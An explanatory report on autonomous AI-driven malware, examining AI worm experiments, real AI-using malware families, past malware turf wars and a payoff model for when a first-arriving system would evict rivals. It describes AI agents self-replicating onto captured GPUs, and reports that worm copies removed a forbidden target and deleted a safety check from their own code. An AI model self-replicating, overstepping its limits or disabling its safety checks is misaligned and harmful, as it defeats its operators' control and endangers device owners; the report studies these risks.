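# Rivalry between autonomous malware systems and the first arrival's incentive to eliminate later ones

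## What is autonomous malware, and what would rival versions fight over?

Malware is software made to act against the interests of whoever owns the device it runs on. It may steal passwords, encrypt files for ransom or use the device's processor for a stranger's computations. Its operator is the person or group that releases or controls it. A host is any device that the malware has infected or could infect, including laptops, office servers, home routers, security cameras and rented machines in data centres.

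A worm is malware that copies itself from one device to another without human help, whereas much other malware reaches a new victim only when a person does something such as opening an attachment. A botnet is a set of infected devices under one operator's command, which the operator can use to flood a website with traffic or rent out to other criminals. Often an operator releases a worm, and the devices it infects become the botnet.

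In 1988, Robert Morris released a worm that spread through much of the internet of the time. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). Worms of this kind exploit a fixed list of weaknesses chosen in advance, so they can't keep spreading once owners repair those weaknesses.

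Instead of following a fixed list, autonomous malware uses an AI model to choose targets and actions without a human directing each step. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can write computer code, read the result of a command and propose what to try next. Malware can reach such a model over the internet through a commercial service, but the company running the service can refuse to answer or close the account. Malware can also use captured hardware to run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, and then no company controls its access to the model.

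### The conjecture, link by link

Devices with weak security attract more than one intruder. Operators of ordinary botnets have competed for the same devices for two decades, and autonomous malware might carry on that contest with more skill. From this comes a conjecture about where the contest would end. It runs as a chain:

1. Several operators release autonomous malware of roughly similar ability.
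2. Their systems can infect the same hosts.
3. Sharing a host costs each system something that its operator values.
4. The system that arrives first, the incumbent, can remove a rival that has got in (eviction) or close the host's weaknesses so that no newcomer can enter (lockout).
5. Across the whole population of hosts, one system ends up dominant.

The conclusion depends on all five links. If sharing a machine barely hurts the incumbent, evicting a newcomer isn't worth the effort. If a newcomer can evict as easily as an incumbent can, machines pass back and forth and arriving first gives little advantage. An incumbent that can hold one machine may also be unable to hold millions, any of which its owner may wipe tomorrow. The sections below examine each link. There appear to be no public reports so far of two AI-driven systems fighting over a device, so most of the evidence comes from botnets,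 models of competing epidemics, and experiments with AI agents, which are programs that let a language model act through tools as well as answer questions.

### A worm that plans its own attacks

The first link depends on autonomous malware working. Until 2026 there was good reason to doubt that it could, at least for malware that carries its own model. Earlier evaluators had judged that small models were too weak for the job if they could fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), a chip that runs AI models quickly. Guan and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, built a worm to test whether such malware could work.

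The researchers took an unaltered open-weight model published in 2025 and wrapped it in software that splits an attack into stages, keeps notes and supplies technical facts the model lacks. They tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were well-known software flaws, and others were careless mistakes, such as an unchanged password. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm with no information about the network's layout or weaknesses and let it run for seven days without intervening.

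On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts and set up working copies of itself on 20.4. Copies made further copies, through 5.1 generations on average and seven at most. Guan and colleagues report that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, which newspapers described as nearly three-quarters, but 23.1 of 33 hosts is 70%. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3 gives 73.8%, so that figure appears to be the worm's success rate among the vulnerabilities it found. Their figure for copying, 61.8% of the network, does match 20.4 of 33 hosts.

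The worm took control of a host in 44% of attempts. In most of the failures, the model had picked a sensible approach but the attack code was faulty. Results varied widely by host, with one compromised in all 15 attempts and another in only 1 of 54. The worm kept spreading because a host that had resisted one copy would later be attacked by another, which reasoned afresh. Repeated attempts made it slow, as each target took hundreds of calls to the model and the worm needed about five days to reach half the network. The worm could also learn about new flaws by reading published advisories. Three of the hosts had flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended, and the worm took control of them in 41 of 67 attempts.

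The finding most relevant to rivalry is that such a worm can run on stolen processing power, though the evidence is a little weaker than the headline claim. Five of the 33 hosts represented machines with GPUs. By design, a worm that captures one of these installs the model there, and copies on weaker devices send their queries to it. But the team had only 30 GPUs for 15 networks running at once, so in the main runs a shared pool outside the networks did all the reasoning. The team tested installing the model separately. Given administrator access to the GPU hosts, the worm set up a working model and a copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary copy that relied on a model elsewhere. Each part of the cycle worked, but no propagation run combined them all.

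A month earlier, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had reported a similar result in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They tested whether AI agents could break into a server and install a complete working model on it. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that fits on one data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. In one demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, it copied itself three times in a row in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each copy attacking the next machine and no human help after the first instruction. The targets were easy, with a single flaw each and no defences. The improvement between models may matter more than the success rate of any one model. When the researchers had Anthropic's commercial models do the break-in and install Qwen's files, the success rate rose from 6% for a model released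 in May 2025 to 81% for one released in February 2026.

Neither group's agents had to get past a defender. The Toronto network had no antivirus software and no active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, told Live Science's *You can't patch your way out of it* that this was "at best a lab-based proof of concept in a target-rich test environment". He thought even basic monitoring could flag some of the worm's scanning and repeated break-in attempts. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares*, that a worm that brings its own model has to move very large files around a network, and that this traffic stands out. He expects this advantage for defenders to fade as models shrink.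 Guan and colleagues concede most of this. They chose to give their worm no means of hiding, and they warn that a version built by criminals might not leave the same traces.

These objections concern how far and how fast such a worm would spread in a defended network. They are weaker against the claim that somebody could build one. Both groups also used models that newer ones have since surpassed.

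In the Toronto paper, no other malware was present on the network, and Guan and colleagues do not describe how their worm would respond to any. They did design copies of the worm to avoid interfering with each other. A copy reserves a target before attacking it and skips hosts that another copy has already taken. They also note that surviving copies can retake a host after its owner cleans it.

A single surviving copy can be enough to restart the spread. In one run, which the researchers left out of their results, the worm's own files accidentally included a file of administrator passwords for the test network, and the copies found it and spread quickly. After 80 hours the researchers shut the copies down by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and spread through the network again. Anyone trying to remove a rival system permanently would also have to find every copy, without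 a list of where they are.

### AI-using malware outside the laboratory

Criminals and spies already use malware with AI in it, though most of it falls well short of the Toronto prototype. The earliest known case in real attacks is LAMEHUG, which Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported in July 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026). By November of that year, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers who had used AI to work faster were now deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations. Google's analysts track LAMEHUG as PROMPTSTEAL and link its use to APT28, a Russian state hacking group. They also described PROMPTFLUX, which uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code every hour so that antivirus programs won't recognise it, according to SiliconANGLE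 (2025). The analysts called such malware "still nascent", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google*.

Programs like these request code from a model while carrying out a job that a human author laid out. In other cases AI does even less once the program is running. CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, which hackers with suspected Russian links used against Ukrainian organisations, contain pointless code that a model wrote before release to disguise the rest.

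PROMPTSPY, a program that gives intruders access to Android phones, goes further. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of the screen, and Gemini returns the taps and swipes needed to reach that goal. Google's analysts see this as a move toward attacks that run themselves. But the operators keep some control. They can relaunch PROMPTSPY remotely when a phone has gone idle and replace its settings, including the keys to its Gemini account, while it runs.

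AI can also do much of the operator's work. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a live botnet through an AI assistant. He moved its whole command system in six minutes and did 11% of the work himself. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the company's own model carried out 80 to 90% of the operations and humans stepped in at four to six decision points. A person still directs botnets and campaigns of this kind, and could in principle make a deal with a competitor or call off a fight.

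CLOSEDQUORUM, which the security company Cisco Talos disclosed in September 2026, is the nearest thing to malware without an operator. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes its command and control, the part of an attack in which malware ordinarily waits for orders, as fully autonomous. The program prompts four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) to vote on its next step from a fixed menu of stealing data, injecting code into another program, or securing its continued presence on the machine, and then carries out the winning option.

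CLOSEDQUORUM is autonomous only within a narrow menu of actions. None of them lets it spread to another device, so it is not a worm. Infobae's *Cisco Talos descubrió un malware que consulta a cuatro IA* (2026) reported that Cisco Talos found no sign of real victims and that the sample it examined had dummy values in place of account keys. The program also depends on companies that have strong reasons to cut it off. SC Media's *First 'autonomous AI C2 implant' uses panel of models to vote* lists refusals, usage limits and closed accounts among the things that could stop it.

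Ryan Fetterman, the Talos researcher behind the discovery, expected to find dozens of documented cases of malware with AI built in. Infobae reports that he found nine families, several of them researchers' demonstrations, and that months of searching turned up 20 more previously unreported samples. Talos has confirmed further families that it has yet to publish. The conjecture requires malware that both runs without an operator and copies itself from host to host. None of the programs described here from real attacks does both, and the programs that do have so far come from laboratories.

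### What is scarce on a host

If two such systems infected the same device, they would have at least four things to compete for, and sharing would affect each one differently.

**Control of the host.** Administrator rights let a program change almost anything on a device, including another program with the same rights. If two malware systems both have these rights, either can delete the other, so neither can count on keeping the machine, even if they aren't currently fighting.

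Rival malware systems can share a host's processing power, but each one leaves less for the others. This greatly affects malware that reasons on the host for weeks, but hardly affects malware that only copies a file of passwords and leaves.

**Bandwidth.** Malware uses the host's connection to send out stolen data and attack other hosts. AI-driven malware may also need it to transfer the model. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, agents downloaded the model files from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the previous host. This spares the previous host's connection but still uses the new host's.

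Rival versions would also compete over time before discovery, because a noisy newcomer can shorten the incumbent's time on a device as well as its own. If the newcomer's scanning prompts the owner to investigate, the cleanup is likely to remove both. A stealthy incumbent may therefore lose a host because of a noisy rival, even when the device has power and bandwidth to spare.

In the Toronto experiment, copies of the same worm may sometimes have interfered with each other. Guan and colleagues report that some attacks failed even though the worm used the right method, because the target's software had already stopped responding properly, probably after an earlier copy's attempt damaged it. Those copies were built to coordinate, so unrelated malware systems would presumably interfere with each other more often, though nobody has measured how much more.

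Malware that runs its own model may compete hardest for a small class of machines. The Toronto model needs a GPU with about 80 gigabytes of memory, so it cannot run on the routers and cameras that make up ordinary botnets. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenues and reported prices that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs shipped over four years, most of them of types that can hold the model. These chips are in cloud providers' data centres, research clusters and company networks.

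The experiment also suggests how much one such machine matters to a worm. It used 30 GPUs for 15 networks, or two per network. Two GPUs could process about ten questions at once, which was enough for a worm to spread to about twenty hosts. A worm that lost one of its two GPUs to a rival would lose roughly half its capacity to plan, and this would affect its copies on every device.

Some of these processors may have too little memory for rival systems to share usefully. Guan and colleagues found that a card with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the model and handle about three requests at a time, while a card with 96 gigabytes could handle about six. If memory was the only limit, the extra 16 gigabytes allowed three more requests, which implies that the model took up roughly 64 gigabytes. Neither card could hold two models of that size. A newcomer would have to displace the incumbent's model,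 use a much smaller one, or send its questions elsewhere. Newer cards with 141 gigabytes or more could hold both models, so this rough inference applies only to part of the stock, and that part will shrink.

Two developments would give an incumbent less reason to fight over any one host, because each would widen the range of hosts worth having. The first is malware like CLOSEDQUORUM, which needs no GPU because it queries commercial services. It does need working account keys, but Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could steal those from the machines it infects. The second is that consumer devices are getting better at running models. Guan and colleagues write in a summary of the research on their laboratory's website that this increases the reasoning power available to such worms.

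### Where rivals would come from

The simplest source of rival systems is independent invention. The Toronto team and Air and colleagues published different designs less than four weeks apart. Guan and colleagues think it likely that criminals and state hackers are doing similar work. Mike Wilkes, head of security at Aikido, assumed the same in TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*. Neither offers evidence beyond the reasonable thought that other groups can do what one group can. Systems developed separately may still be able to infect some of the same hosts, because they draw on the same public advisories and look for the same weak passwords.

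Rivals appear faster when code is copied, as happened after the source code of the Mirai botnet leaked in 2016 and variants spread. The Toronto team has kept its worm's code private and is working out how to give vetted researchers access. Air and colleagues published their experimental set-up, including instructions and scripts, but it attacks deliberately weak test servers and would need more work to become a working weapon. Selling malware as a service could also produce rivals. According to SC Media, researchers at Cisco Talos believe the developer of CLOSEDQUORUM meant to supply it to other criminals this way, building each customer's own keys into that customer's copy. The customers would then hold nearly identical systems with the same abilities, so the overlap in hosts, the second link of the chain, would follow almost automatically.

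An operator can also compete with their own earlier malware. A new version of a worm will meet old copies that still occupy hosts, and there must be a way to determine which one stays. PROMPTSPY's operators avoid part of this problem because they can change its settings without reinstalling it. A worm with no central point of control, like the one Guan and colleagues designed, has no sure way to update every copy.

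Copies might even diverge without anyone releasing a new version. Guan and colleagues did not instruct their worm to change its own code, yet it did so several times. Some copies removed an address from a list of forbidden targets, and others deleted a safety check that had stopped them from starting on a new host. Copies also rely on shared code to recognise and spare one another, so a copy that altered that code could become a rival to the others. The team reports no such split, but seven days is a short time for one to appear.

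## How has earlier malware dealt with its competitors?

Malware authors have been attacking one another's programs since at least 2004. Almost all of these conflicts predate malware that uses AI. People chose which rivals to target in advance, and the programs followed fixed instructions. This history is still relevant to the fourth link of the chain, that an incumbent can remove rivals or keep them out, because an autonomous system would have much the same methods available.

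### Ways to attack a rival

The most direct method is eviction, in which the malware searches a host for a rival's programs, stops them and deletes their files. This frees the processing power and bandwidth they were using. But deleting a program doesn't repair the weakness that let it in, so the rival may return within an hour. The attacker also has to recognise the rival, which older malware does by checking a list of names.

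Lockout, in which malware closes a weakness in the machine it has infected, keeps out any rival that needs that weakness, including rivals the malware's author has never heard of. It does not remove rivals already inside or stop those that use another route. It can also break something the owner relies on, which may prompt the owner to investigate.

Capture means taking over what a rival has built. Some malware leaves a backdoor, a hidden way into a host, and anyone else who knows how to use it can install other software there. Canada's cyber incident response centre, CCIRC, warned in *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Miner Distribution Campaign* about a backdoor that one criminal group was using and others could use too. An operator who captured a rival's command system would gain all the rival's hosts at once, unless those hosts obeyed only orders carrying the original operator's digital signature.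 None of the conflicts described below involved capturing a command system.

Flooding a rival's command servers with traffic is easier than removing its malware from infected hosts, because the attacker needs no access to those hosts. The flood may stop all of them from receiving orders at once, but they remain infected, and the rival regains control once the flood stops or the servers move.

An operator can also target the rival malware's author by publishing their name or reporting them to the police. An arrest stops new versions from appearing, which deleting copies from individual hosts can't do. But existing copies of a worm can keep spreading without their author, so this method would be least effective against malware built to run autonomously.

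### Netsky against Bagle and Mydoom, 2004

Bagle and Mydoom, two worms that spread by email, appeared in January 2004. Netsky, written by a German teenager named Sven Jaschan, followed on 16 February and was the first of the three to attack the others. By 3 March, The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004) was reporting three new versions of Netsky designed to remove both older worms from Windows computers.

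Rival worm writers responded to Netsky in their own code. According to Silicon Republic's *It's war as worm writers trade secret insults in code* (2004), researchers found a message in one version of Bagle telling Netsky's author "don't ruin our business". Mydoom's authors released an updated version that Netsky could not remove.

Kaspersky's *Virus-Writers Declare War On Each Other* (2004) counted five new versions across Netsky, Bagle and Mydoom in three hours on 3 March. By June there were about 29 versions of Netsky, 28 of Bagle and 10 of Mydoom. The quarrel can't explain all of these, because authors also release new versions to get past antivirus software.

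It is less clear how far the removals were mutual. Kaspersky Lab's *Malware Evolution* (2007) describes the worms of 2004 as deleting one another, but The Register's report from the time describes removals only by Netsky.

The two sides seem to have wanted different things. Chris Belthoff, an analyst at the antivirus company Sophos, told the NZ Herald that spammers were probably behind Bagle and Mydoom, since many versions left computers open to being used for sending spam. He saw no profit motive in Netsky and thought its author might be jealous of the attention the others were getting. Steven Sundermeier of Central Command, another security company, wondered whether the feud was a smokescreen for a coordinated campaign. Jaschan's confession to writing Netsky makes coordination less likely.

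Neither Netsky nor Bagle wiped out the other, despite dozens of new versions. German police arrested Jaschan, Netsky's author, in May 2004, and Kaspersky Lab treats the arrest as the end of the war. Bagle's creators continued to operate, and one version of Netsky remained the most common malware in email until October 2006.

### Storm against Warezov, 2007

Warezov, another email worm, began spreading in the autumn of 2006. It turned infected computers into relays for spam, and Kaspersky Lab had detected more than 400 versions by the end of the year. Zhelatin, better known as Storm, first appeared in January 2007 in emails with false headlines about disasters and dead leaders.

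Storm's operators attacked first, using their infected computers to flood websites belonging to Warezov's operators and several anti-spam sites with traffic. The Register's *Imperfect Storm aids spammers* (2007) reported that the floods hit at least five of Warezov's command servers.

Warezov's operators redirected Storm's attack, according to an analysis on Sophos's website. They changed the records for some of their domain names so that the names led to Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation. This worked because Storm's operators identified their targets by domain names that Warezov's operators controlled. When Storm's operators updated their target list to follow those names, their botnet began flooding Spamhaus instead.

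Kaspersky Lab says Warezov's operators began responding to Storm's attacks in March, by which time Bagle's authors had also returned. The motive was plainly money, since all three groups sold their services to spammers, who paid the most for the biggest botnet and the longest list of addresses.

ITPro's *Criminal gangs engage in turf war over botnets* reported that the groups were forcing each other's malware off victims' computers, but the Kaspersky Lab report it summarised describes this only for 2004. In its announcement of the report, Kaspersky Lab (2007) mentioned floods against rivals' servers and unspecified "other methods". The firm evidence for 2007 therefore concerns attacks on command servers, and there is little evidence that either worm removed the other from infected computers.

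Warezov survived the floods. It went quiet at about the time US prosecutors indicted Alan Ralsky, a well-known spammer. Stewart (2008), in *The Return of Warezov*, could not tell whether Ralsky had been a customer or the operators had been scared off. Later in 2008 Warezov was sending spam again, just as Storm, which had started the fight, appeared to have died down, as eWeek noted in *Warezov Botnet Is Back in the Spam Game*.

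### Adylkuzz and the closed door, 2017

Adylkuzz comes closest to the conjecture, because it arrived first and kept a later arrival, WannaCry, out of the machines it had infected. It is a cryptocurrency miner, a program that uses a computer's processor to earn digital money, in this case for whoever infected the machine. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* traces the campaign to 2 May 2017 at the latest and perhaps to 24 April. When WannaCry began spreading through the same Windows flaw on 12 May, Adylkuzz had already been shutting off the affected service on every machine it infected.

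Proofpoint's researchers found the Adylkuzz miner by accident. They put a vulnerable machine online to catch WannaCry, and Adylkuzz infected it within 20 minutes. The same thing happened each time they repeated the test. They suggest that Adylkuzz may have limited WannaCry's spread, but they do not estimate how many machines it protected.

The miner's developers did not need to know that WannaCry was coming, because closing a route into the machine kept out anything that depended on it. But the infection was noticeable. Owners lost access to shared files and their machines slowed down, and several large organisations reported network trouble that they at first blamed on WannaCry.

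Two details limit the parallel between Adylkuzz and autonomous malware. Symantec pointed out that Adylkuzz could not copy itself, so its operators had to infect each machine from their own servers. The operators were also after money, and three of their accounts received a little over $43,000. They may have blocked other malware simply because it was an easy way to protect the miner's share of the processor.

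### Fbot and its makers, 2018

In September 2018, researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 noticed a botnet, Fbot, whose only visible purpose was to remove another one. 360 Netlab's *Fbot, A Satori Related Botnet Using Block-chain DNS System* (2018) reports that it spread to Android devices by the same route as an existing mining program, uninstalled that program and stopped several others. The miner's family had been on such devices since at least February, so Fbot was the newcomer. It also contained a website-flooding component from Mirai's leaked code, but the researchers saw no orders to use it.

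360 Netlab had already linked Fbot, a botnet that removes cryptomining malware from devices, to the domains and servers of Satori, a criminal botnet. This was a reason to doubt that a vigilante had made Fbot, a possibility that Security Boulevard's *Unusual IoT Botnet Removes Cryptomining Malware from Devices* (2018) raised because people have occasionally released worms meant to protect devices.

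By February 2019 a new version of Fbot had infected devices at 24,528 IP addresses, mostly video recorders and cameras, and could carry out five types of flooding attack, according to 360 Netlab's *The new developments Of the FBot* (2019). That September Kenneth Schuchman, a 21-year-old American, pleaded guilty to helping build a series of botnets that included Fbot. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2020), the group's main aim was to sell access to the botnets. That explains why the group built Fbot, but not why Fbot targeted one particular cryptocurrency miner. The obvious guess is that the group wanted to keep the devices free for its customers.

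The group's members also fought each other. ZDNet's *Author of multiple IoT botnets pleads guilty* reports that Schuchman split from his two partners, known as Vamp and Drake, in April 2018. He and Vamp then built botnets to hinder each other's operations, but they had reconciled by July.

He fell out with Drake while on release. He used information from the investigation to find Drake's home address and arranged a false emergency report that brought a large police response (KrebsOnSecurity, 2019). Such a hoax endangers a person but doesn't remove anything from an infected device.

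### Miners that clear out other miners, 2019

Cryptocurrency miners have an unusually strong incentive to remove one another, because the more processing power each one gets, the more it can mine. In February 2019, a decoy machine run by Trend Micro caught a script that removed a long list of other miners and malware from Linux computers before installing its own miner. Trend Micro had seen malware delete competitors before, but had never seen Linux malware do it on this scale.

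Trend Micro's *Linux Miner Copies Scripts, Removes Other Malware* found that most of a new Linux miner's code came from KORKERDS, a rival miner collected the previous November. The new miner's author had copied the code and then added KORKERDS to the list of malware it removes. Trend Micro attributes this to profit, and nothing in the case requires another explanation.

### PCPJack against TeamPCP, 2026

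Malware still removes its competitors. On 28 April 2026, researchers at SentinelLABS found a worm, which they named PCPJack, that starts by removing TeamPCP's tools from a cloud server. TeamPCP is a criminal group that had become notorious earlier that year for compromising a popular security scanner. The worm then steals passwords and access keys and sends them to its operator, along with a report of whether it has replaced TeamPCP on that machine.

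In *PCPJack* (2026), SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of TeamPCP is behind the worm, chiefly because it resembles the group's early campaigns, but admits it has no proof. SentinelLABS also finds it odd that the worm targets TeamPCP, since many other groups steal passwords from cloud servers and leave recognisable traces.

Profit explains PCPJack's behavior less well than it explains the miners'. PCPJack does no mining, and a program that copies passwords loses little by sharing a host. Stolen passwords might sell for more if nobody else had them, but that would give its operator a reason to remove every password thief. A grudge against TeamPCP, or close knowledge of its tools, would better explain the narrow target.

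### Profit, grudges and reputation

Most of these operators wanted money, but some also wanted attention. Schuchman, who called himself Nexus Zeta, tried several times to get the security journalist Brian Krebs to write about his botnet, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018). In a reply to a reader's comment on KrebsOnSecurity (2020), Krebs wrote that many young men in this business want their peers to notice them, and that their goals may have little to do with money. Belthoff interpreted Netsky similarly.

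Of these motives, profit would carry over best to software acting without its operator, because programs on the same host compete for limited processor capacity. A program meant to mine, or to run a large model on the host, does worse when a rival takes half the processor, so it could decide to evict the rival as a step towards its goal even if nobody had told it to fight. Reputation would not carry over in this way, because publicity doesn't help a program with its task unless the operator has made publicity part of that task.

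An operator can write a grudge into malware before release, as someone apparently did with PCPJack, and it would persist after the operator had lost interest. Schuchman and Vamp could end their contest after three months because both still controlled their botnets. If operators had no way to send commands to their malware, they could agree to a truce but could not make the malware stop fighting.

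### How eviction became a standard feature

Much of the malware that removes rivals does so without anyone having worked out whether it is worthwhile. In *Worm War*, Hilt, Mercês and colleagues studied the botnets that compete for home routers and found no technical reason why several couldn't share a router, but the botnets' operators don't want to share the bandwidth.

The ability to stop competitors spread as people copied code. Most of these botnets descend from the freely available code of Mirai, Kaiten or Qbot. Mirai's original code could stop one named competitor, and anyone who copied it could change the name or add others. Newer versions of Kaiten and Qbot have gained the same ability. Sellers on criminal forums advertise a "bot killer" feature, and some offer it with a private botnet and set-up help for a little over $150.

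Once malware has a feature for removing competitors, extending it takes almost no effort. Hilt and colleagues found 438 program names on the removal list of one botnet, Momentum. A developer who can add a rival with one line of text has little reason to ask whether that rival is doing any harm. The frequency of eviction therefore shows mainly that eviction is easy, and is weak evidence for the third link of the chain, that sharing a host harms malware.

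### What a list of rivals misses

A list catches only the malware its author already knows about. If a rival renames its program or releases a slightly different version, the list no longer matches. Mydoom's authors escaped Netsky this way with a single update. Antivirus companies have long had the same problem. ACM Queue reported that malware writers could test their code against antivirus software and, if it was caught, often needed only a small change to get through. Few criminals could update a list of rivals as fast as Kaspersky, which added 2,000 new signatures (the patterns its software uses to recognise malware) in January 2005 and 10,000 in November 2006.

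Lists also favour the newcomer. A newcomer's author can examine malware already in circulation and list it, while the incumbent's author had to finish before the newcomer existed. An incumbent can catch up only if its operator notices the threat and sends out an update in time. This may partly explain why the newcomer attacked in five of the six conflicts described here, the reverse of what the conjecture predicts. The exception, Adylkuzz, used lockout, which requires no knowledge of the rival. Six well-publicised cases are too few to establish a rule, but newcomers would have the same advantage over any malware that identifies rivals by name.

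Malware that could recognise a rival by its behaviour would not have this handicap. It might detect an unfamiliar program using most of the processor or trying to break into other machines, and classify it as a rival. The incumbent could then remove a program that nobody had seen before, without waiting for its own operator to act. A language model like the one in the Toronto worm seems suited to this job, though the Toronto researchers did not test it on rival malware.

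Recognising rivals by their behaviour would also help newcomers, which could find incumbents that had changed their names. The first arrival would therefore lose one disadvantage without necessarily gaining an advantage. Recognition by behaviour also produces mistakes that a list of exact names mostly avoids. A backup program or a legitimate AI service can look much like malware that uses a lot of computing power, and malware that shuts one down may crash the host or alert its owner. Constant monitoring also uses some of the processing power it is meant to protect.

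## When does it pay the first arrival to remove later ones?

An incumbent that can recognise a newcomer can either remove it or tolerate it. Removal takes effort and may alert the host's owner, so the right choice depends on how much the newcomer would otherwise harm the incumbent.

### The choice on one host

Suppose a host brings the incumbent's operator a value V each day, and the incumbent has a daily chance h of losing the host to a restart, a cleanup or a replacement. The incumbent keeps the host for 1/h days on average, or 100 days if h is 1%, so the host's total expected value is V/h.

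If the incumbent tolerates a rival, it keeps only a share s of the daily value V, and its loss rate rises from h to a higher rate r because owners notice two intruders more easily than one. Tolerating the rival is then worth sV/r.

Eviction costs c and succeeds with probability p. It also adds an amount a to the loss rate, whether or not it succeeds, because stopping programs and deleting files attracts attention. Its expected value is:

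p × V/(h + a) + (1 − p) × sV/(r + a) − c

The first term covers success, when the incumbent has the host to itself again, and the second covers failure, when it still has to share the host.

The numbers below are illustrative, not measured. V = 1, so every value is in days of full income from the host, and h = 0.01, c = 5, p = 0.7 and a = 0.003. In one case, the incumbent uses the host heavily and a rival takes much of what it needs. In the other, the incumbent spies quietly and a rival barely affects it.

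| | Heavy user | Quiet spy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of value left with a rival (s) | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Loss rate with a rival (r) | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Value of tolerating | 30 | 89 |
| Value after a successful eviction, before its cost | 77 | 77 |
| Value after a failed eviction, before its cost | 26 | 70 |
| Expected value of trying to evict, after its cost | 57 | 70 |

The heavy user should evict the rival, and would still gain from trying if the chance of success were only 18%. The quiet spy should leave the rival alone, because evicting it attracts more attention than the rival does. Even if eviction used no resources and always worked, the spy would end up with 77 instead of 89. If eviction attracted no attention, trying it would be worth about 92 to the spy, slightly more than leaving the rival alone.

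The attention a rival draws also matters a great deal when the rival is a heavy user. If the rival took 40% of the value but left the loss rate at 0.01, tolerating it would be worth 60 and trying to evict it about 63. Most of the case for eviction in this example therefore comes from the rival shortening the time the host lasts.

Treating the penalty for attracting attention as fixed is a simplification. Eshghi, Sarkar and Venkatesh (2015) modeled an operator who can release either an aggressive malware variant, which spreads but is visible, or a passive one, which stays silent (*Visibility-Aware Optimal Contagion of Malware Epidemics*). The operator does best by releasing only the aggressive variant until a certain time, then only the passive one. Their model has no rival operators, but if eviction follows the same pattern, the first arrival might remove rivals early in its spread and keep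 quiet later.

A rival can also make a host safer for the incumbent. *Adaptive Mitigation of Multi-Virus Propagation* (2016) allows for malware that installs antivirus software and malware that disables it, so one infection can make the next harder or easier. A newcomer that disabled the antivirus software might lengthen the incumbent's stay. Eviction can also provoke retaliation, which belongs in c. In 2007, Techdirt's *Botnet vs. Botnet* reported that a botnet had disabled rival criminals' malware and that those criminals were attacking it in return.

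### What the operator uses the host for

Cryptocurrency mining gives the first arrival the clearest reason to remove later ones, because a second miner cuts its revenue. Wixey's *Multiple attackers* (2022), a study of organisations that several criminal groups had attacked, reports that one miner, Tor2Mine, has a separate script for stopping the programs of more than 70 competitors. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (2019) notes that mining also slows a computer enough that its user may notice, so some miners run only when the processor is idle. A second miner that did not wait would defeat this precaution by slowing the computer anyway.

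Flooding attacks give a weaker reason to evict rivals. Hilt and colleagues say botnets fight over home routers because the botnet with the most routers is the most powerful. But a flood needs a router's bandwidth only while it lasts, so two botnets could share the router with little loss unless they attacked at the same time. Eviction makes more sense when even a small gain justifies it, which is the case when c is close to zero, as it is for malware that only checks a list of names copied from older code.

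Spies often have good reasons to tolerate other intruders on a machine, and they can also leave. The Intercept's *Leaked Files Show How the NSA Tracks Other Countries’ Hackers* (2018) describes scripts that the US National Security Agency used to look for other countries' spies on machines it had broken into. By 2013 the agency was tracking at least 45 foreign spying operations. It worried that other hackers would steal its tools or carelessly expose its work, and it might respond by withdrawing or taking extra care. In one case it instructed staff to pull back if they found a particular unknown program. The article quotes no instruction to remove a rival.

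A rival can also be useful to a spy. The agency watched what foreign hackers were stealing, and one intelligence official told The Intercept that several intruders on the same machine suggested a valuable target. In 2014 Kaspersky found tools from six espionage groups on one machine at a research institute in the Middle East. The payoff model leaves out the spy's largest possible loss: exposure on one host can reveal tools in use on many others. Including this loss would strengthen the case for avoiding a fight that is easy to detect, but also the case for leaving before an easily detected rival brings in investigators.

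The hardest contests could be over hosts used to run an AI model. If a graphics card can hold only one large model, sharing leaves the incumbent with nothing unless it switches to a smaller model or sends its questions elsewhere. With s = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, tolerating the newcomer is worth nothing and trying to evict it is worth about 49. The host may be worth even more if copies on weaker devices rely on it for their reasoning, as with the Toronto worm, because its daily value then includes the work those copies couldn't do without it.

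### When a newcomer ruins the host

The formula V/h assumes that a host brings in a little money every day. Ransomware, which encrypts files and demands money for their return, is designed to collect one large payment and usually ends the host's ordinary use. A program that wipes data also ends that use. A newcomer of either kind doesn't need to evict the incumbent, since it only has to hold the host until the damage is done. The owner is then likely to take the machine offline and rebuild it, which leaves the two programs nothing to compete for.

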